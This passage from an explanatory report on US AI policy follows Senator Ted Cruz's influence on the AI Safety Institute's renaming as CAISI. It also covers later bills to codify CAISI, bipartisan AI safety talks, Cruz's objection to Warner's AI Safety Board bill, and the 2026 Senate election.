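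The tests were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The institute's draft guidance on misuse had covered all three. Lutnick also made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" for testing and joint research, which kept much of the role that Biden's National Security Memorandum had given the institute. The greater attention to foreign systems and the instruction to resist foreign regulation were new.

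Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had opposed the cuts, called the new centre a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. The list of tasks supports Carson's view where testing is concerned. Carvao is right that the government's priorities had shifted, but the institute's own guidance had left bias for other documents to cover from the start, so its testing staff had less to give up than the new name suggests.

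### The AI Action Plan

The White House turned to those other documents on 23 July, when it published *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan directed the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. Cruz had singled out much the same three subjects in NIST's Profile at the markup a year earlier. This is the closest match between his 2024 statements and the administration's actions.

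The plan also assigned CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers, and to study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions or censored their answers. Separately, it called for the government to buy language models only from developers who kept them "free from top-down ideological bias". Cruz had warned that officials could use supposedly voluntary standards to influence the output of AI systems. The purchasing rule also gives officials that kind of influence, and backs it with government spending.

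### Cruz's demands and the outcome

| What Cruz sought in 2024 | Position at the end of July 2025 |
|---|---|
| No statute for the institute | He got this, but the office continued inside NIST. |
| An end to Biden's AI order | Trump revoked it in January. |
| No federal guidance promoting equity in AI or action against misinformation | CAISI's remit mentions neither, and the White House had told NIST to revise its framework. |
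| Resistance to European-style regulation | CAISI had instructions to oppose burdensome foreign rules. |
| Action on specific harms instead of "AI safety" in general | CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks", but officials still chose which ones to test. |
| Less influence for large AI companies | CAISI became industry's main contact in government and still relied on developers' cooperation. |
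| Approval by Congress for major AI rules, executive oversight of AI and international agreements | He did not get this. Lutnick recast the office by announcement. |

Cruz had the most success on policies Trump also wanted and the least when he wanted to constrain the executive branch or the largest companies. The administration had little reason to accept limits on itself. The AI framework Cruz published that September still listed an overhaul of NIST's AI goals among its priorities, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

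### How much was Cruz's doing

Cruz's best-documented effect was helping to keep the bill out of the NDAA. The institute therefore entered 2025 without a law establishing it, and Lutnick could change its name and tasks without asking Congress. Cruz shares responsibility for this with the other hold-outs, and perhaps with Republican leaders who saw no reason to finish Schumer's package after winning the election.

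There is much less evidence that Cruz shaped what Lutnick put in the institute's place. Lutnick's complaint that national security had been used as a cover for censorship resembles Cruz's complaint about safety, but Trump had issued an order on "ending federal censorship" on his first day in office. When Cantwell asked Lutnick in January whether he supported the order's instructions to agencies, he promised to follow the president's orders "to the fullest extent of the law". Both the department and NIST said Lutnick had acted under Trump's direction, and neither mentioned Cruz.

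Cruz had access to both Lutnick and Vance. He chaired Lutnick's confirmation hearing, where Vance, a former member of the committee, introduced the nominee as his "dear friend", according to the transcript in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-207*. Published accounts do not describe Cruz asking either man to rename the institute or rewrite its remit. The closest thing to a recorded commitment is Lutnick's written promise to work with Cantwell, Young and Cruz on legislation. Four months later, Lutnick acted without legislation.

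Trump's own programme explains more of the change. The 2024 Republican platform said Biden's order imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI and promised to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The party's platform committee approved that text on 8 July, before Cruz spoke at the hearing and the markup. The phrase about human flourishing reappeared in Trump's January order and NIST's March agreement. Cruz may have helped to make these ideas common among Republicans, but he was not their only source.

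Vance's speech in Paris and the British decision also suggest that governments were losing interest in AI safety work on bias and disinformation for reasons that went well beyond the Senate Commerce Committee. Britain had a Labour government and no counterpart to Cruz campaigning against its institute, yet it dropped "safety" from the institute's name and gave up that work almost four months before Lutnick's announcement.

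The new name was more likely modelled on a House bill. In 2024 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed establishing a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" at NIST. Obernolte wanted to keep the office and have it advance "measurement science for AI reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety", according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison with the Senate bill. His bill authorised $10 million for the first year and up to 15 specially appointed staff, and barred federal and state governments from using information that a company supplied under the bill to regulate that company. In February 2025 he said he would introduce it again. Obernolte's bill and Young's offer to rename the institute gave the administration a way to drop the word "safety" while keeping the testing staff. Lutnick's solution was closer to what the institute's Republican supporters had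 proposed than to Cruz's attempt to remove it from the Senate bill altogether.

Those supporters, and the companies that wanted a single place to have their models tested, probably also explain why CAISI kept so much of the institute's work. Cruz's office had endorsed Trump's actions while the institute was facing mass dismissals, but the institute's technical staff kept their jobs.

### What a statute would have changed

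The Senate substitute that the Future of Life Institute examined named the body the "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" and gave NIST 90 days to establish it. It also assigned the institute work on detecting and labelling synthetic content, which NIST dropped from its consortium agreement in March. If the bill had become law, Lutnick would have needed Congress to change the institute's legal name or remove that duty.

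Even if the bill had passed, Lutnick could have changed much of what the office did. The substitute did not specify who would lead the institute or provide any money for it. It allowed the institute to appoint 30 staff but did not protect them from dismissal. Lutnick could have focused on cyberattacks and Chinese models and put little effort into the rest. Most of CAISI's new tasks would have been compatible with the bill. Republicans also controlled both chambers from January 2025 and could have amended the law. Young had already said he would accept a different name.

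The bill that Cruz helped to stop also contained his own amendment, Section 304, which would have banned agency guidance that promoted equity in AI. If Congress had passed the committee's text with the NDAA and kept that section, part of what the Action Plan ordered would have become law seven months before the plan was released, and the AI Safety Institute would have become permanent.

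## Cruz as committee chairman and the return of codification, 2025–26

As chairman, Cruz decided which AI bills the Commerce Committee considered, as Cantwell had in 2024, and he could call witnesses and open inquiries. In his first year, he put more effort into preventing new AI rules, especially in the states, than into NIST or its testing staff.

### A hearing and an inquiry

On 8 May 2025 the committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", with executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. In his opening remarks Cruz warned against guidance documents approved by industry and regulators, which he regarded as disguised regulation. In 2024 he had said much the same about NIST's voluntary advice. During questioning about NIST, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the country did not need the agency to set AI standards, although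 it could be helpful. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had signed the appeal to make the AI Safety Institute permanent.

Cruz also opened an inquiry that year into the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data and AI policy. He asked how it had used grants it received in February 2024 from the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department to help federal agencies "support the equitable use of AI". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he accused the group of promoting left-wing state laws. His main example was the first version of a Texas bill, which would have required companies to test AI systems before using them and made developers liable for discrimination.

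The letter also returned to the AI Safety Institute, whose consortium the Future of Privacy Forum had joined. Cruz wrote that the consortium's real aim was to help the Biden administration build a framework for policing speech. He was right that NIST had asked members to work on AI "fairness", but the grants came from other agencies, and the letter gives no example of the consortium restricting speech. His best evidence against the forum was that, after Trump took office, it had retitled its press release about the grants to remove the reference to Biden's order. That suggests the forum wanted to distance itself from a policy Trump had revoked, not that it misused the money.

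### State laws and federal waivers

In June 2025 Cruz led an attempt to use the Republicans' tax and spending bill to stop states from regulating AI. The House had approved an outright ban on state regulation, but the bill could pass the Senate with a simple majority only if its provisions directly affected the budget. The Texas Tribune reported that Cruz therefore turned the ban into a funding condition, under which a state could draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if it refrained from regulating AI for ten years. Cantwell said a loophole would put all $42 billion of federal broadband funding at risk.

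Cruz's 2024 substitute had also contained a ten-year moratorium, but only on federal rules, so the states could still have legislated. After Trump revoked Biden's order, the states were more likely than the federal government to impose binding rules.

The 2025 moratorium would also have affected NIST indirectly, because its voluntary guidance gained legal force partly through state law. In June, Governor Greg Abbott signed a Texas law that, like Colorado's, let companies cite NIST guidance in their defence. The guidance in the Texas law was the Generative AI Profile, which Cruz had attacked. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, called Cruz's plan "federal overreach".

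Republican senators Josh Hawley, Rand Paul, Ron Johnson and Marsha Blackburn were among the plan's strongest opponents. Blackburn had co-sponsored the bill to codify the institute. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with Cruz voting in favor of removal.

In September 2025 he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let an AI company request a waiver or modification of an existing federal rule that hindered its product. Waivers and modifications would last two years at a time, up to ten years in total. The company would have to describe the risks and how it would reduce them. The agency responsible for the rule would consider the request first, but the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy could overturn a refusal.

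Cruz's new proposal to let a White House office suspend regulations that agencies had made under laws passed by Congress fits awkwardly with his 2024 demand that Congress approve major AI rules. The two proposals share a purpose only if the aim is to have fewer rules, regardless of who removes them.

### Two bills to make CAISI permanent

Young and Cantwell reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026, again with Blackburn and Hickenlooper. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) went to Cruz's committee as S. 3952. Young had already offered to rename the institute, and the new bill used the Trump administration's name for it, CAISI. According to Axios, the bill would authorise CAISI to develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and transparency guidelines with industry. It kept the earlier version's testbeds, prize competitions,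 public datasets and alliance on standards.

Many of Cruz's reasons for opposing the 2024 bill no longer applied. Biden's order had been rescinded, and Lutnick had given CAISI a remit that did not mention misinformation or bias. Even so, Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), which describes the bill in October, mentions no committee vote on it. As ranking member, Cantwell could no longer schedule a markup.

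Codification made more progress in the House. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in statute and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. For fiscal 2026 it had appropriated up to $10 million.

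Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill's progress. The members therefore disagreed about how large the office should be, whereas Cruz's 2024 amendment had sought to remove it from an earlier bill.

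The House committee also approved bills directing NIST to set up a voluntary programme for tracking flaws in AI systems and to support standards for tracing the origin of digital content, a subject NIST had dropped from its consortium agreement.

Obernolte was meanwhile drafting a broader bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would codify CAISI, set safety requirements for advanced models, and limit state AI laws. Such a combination probably appealed more to Cruz than S. 3952, which did not limit state laws. By September he was negotiating a similar deal in the Senate.

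### The talks with Thune and Klobuchar

Cruz's partners were John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, who had written the Take It Down Act with Cruz. Aides said the new bill built on an earlier Thune–Klobuchar bill on AI innovation and accountability, which the Commerce Committee had approved in the previous Congress.

The talks took place amid public alarm about AI. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September after leaders of several large companies called for slower development.

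The senators had not published a text. Congressional aides and lobbyists told Reuters, for which Rozen was writing, that the negotiators were considering several provisions:

- AI companies would have a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.
- The secretary could send government auditors to test companies' products.
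- The government could try to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

These powers went well beyond the 2024 bill, under which testing was voluntary for developers. Exercising them would also require staff. The Commerce Department already had AI safety researchers in the office that Cruz had tried to keep from being written into law.

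In 2024 Cruz had treated large companies' support for the institute as a sign of regulatory capture, but his own committee's bipartisan talks now had industry support too. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, identified OpenAI as the most supportive of the talks. A company in OpenAI's position would gain from a single federal law that overrode state laws.

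For a few days a deal seemed close. Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By the next day Cantwell, who had commented on the legislation but was not one of the negotiators, had made her concerns public. She wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. Gold (2026) expected a difficult negotiation in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.

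Trump was a further obstacle, calling the alarm over AI a "hoax" and saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Cruz as saying his committee was "working hard" on a possible markup, but that the markup depended on bipartisan agreement. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote.

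On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said any markup would have to take place in the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress, adding, "I'm frustrated by that."

### Cruz blocks Warner's bill

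Later that day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different AI safety bill by unanimous consent. Cruz objected.

Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to prepare safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, whereas CAISI could only ask for access. These developers would also have had to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

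Warner told the Senate that he had pared the bill down as far as possible and that every member he had talked to agreed on the need to act. He argued that Congress might miss its chance to deal with AI's effects on jobs, liability and national security unless it got safety right. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, argued against relying on voluntary promises, asking whether companies preparing for the largest initial public offerings in history would put safety ahead of their share price. Trump and technology executives had met at the White House that day and signed a statement making each company responsible for developing its own technology safely.

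According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said that a federal law had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

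Cruz's point about haste was fair, because the bill did not yet have a number and passing it by unanimous consent would have skipped the committee stage and any chance to amend it. Warner probably expected an objection and wanted to make Republicans state their position. Cruz's complaint about closed lawmaking was weaker, because his own draft was still secret and the senior Democrat on his committee had no part in negotiating it.

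The disagreement over the Commerce Department was also narrower than it sounded. The draft Cruz was discussing would have let the commerce secretary demand evidence and send in auditors. Its main safeguard was that a company could go to court if the government tried to block a model. That difference matters because a court can require officials to justify a decision, but the department would still have had considerable power over developers.

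### What changed in Cruz's position

In July 2024, Cruz dismissed the existential dangers of AI as "all theoretical". In September 2026 he said he shared the concerns about AI safety, and he was working on a bill that would have made some oversight compulsory. He had left open in 2024 who should test new models for dangerous capabilities. Under the draft bill, Commerce Department auditors could do so.

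It is unclear how much of the draft he personally favoured. Klobuchar publicly called for developers to work with government experts on testing, but Cruz's spokesperson did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the terms. His concern was not entirely new. In June 2025 the Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas non-profit, was planning advertisements to remind conservatives that their own politicians, including Cruz, had warned that AI might go "rogue".

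Cruz still distrusted officials' discretion, but he now looked to judges to restrain them, rather than to Congress as he had in 2024. He still argued that regulation could help China. He had also made opposition to state laws a condition of his support for a federal one. The reasons Roll Call reported for his objection to Warner's bill did not include the charge of censorship, which had been central to his case in 2024 and was repeated in the 2025 inquiry.

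### CAISI at the end of 2026

While senators discussed giving the Commerce Department more power over AI companies, the department's testing office, CAISI, was losing its leadership and independence. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the office temporarily.

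In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a "tiny" office that still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its job was still to assess the safety of new AI models, but its staff were reporting to the White House.

In 2024 Cruz warned that White House political officials would run the institute if Congress made it permanent. Two years later the White House was directing its successor, CAISI, although Congress had not codified it. A statute would have left CAISI in the executive branch but could have required it to publish its findings and report to NIST's director. Trahan similarly argued that her bill with Obernolte would keep responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it".

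CAISI also faced competition for influence within the government. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that the task force had 120 days to analyse AI's risks and opportunities, so its findings were due in early 2027.

### The election and the committee

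Democrats won the Senate in November, gaining a net four seats for a majority of at least 51 to 49, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). They also won the House. Cruz will therefore lose the chairmanship when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate* explains that seniority usually counts most in choosing Senate chairs, so Cantwell is the likely successor. Cruz would probably become ranking member again.

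Cantwell's plans had grown since she co-sponsored S. 3952. In October she published a framework under which NIST would set safety standards for advanced models, government and outside experts would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. A Democratic aide said penalties could be civil or criminal. The framework would give NIST a role in binding regulation, which Cruz had feared in 2024, when NIST's guidance was still voluntary.

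By late November, Senate Democrats were debating how to pass AI legislation quickly in the new Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). One senator proposed a select committee on AI, which could take some of the work away from the Commerce Committee. S. 3952, Obernolte's bill and any agreement from the Cruz–Thune–Klobuchar talks would have to pass before 3 January or start again in the new Congress.

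Cantwell would be able to schedule a markup without Cruz's agreement, as she did in 2024. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so she would still need Republican support, and Trump could veto whatever passed.
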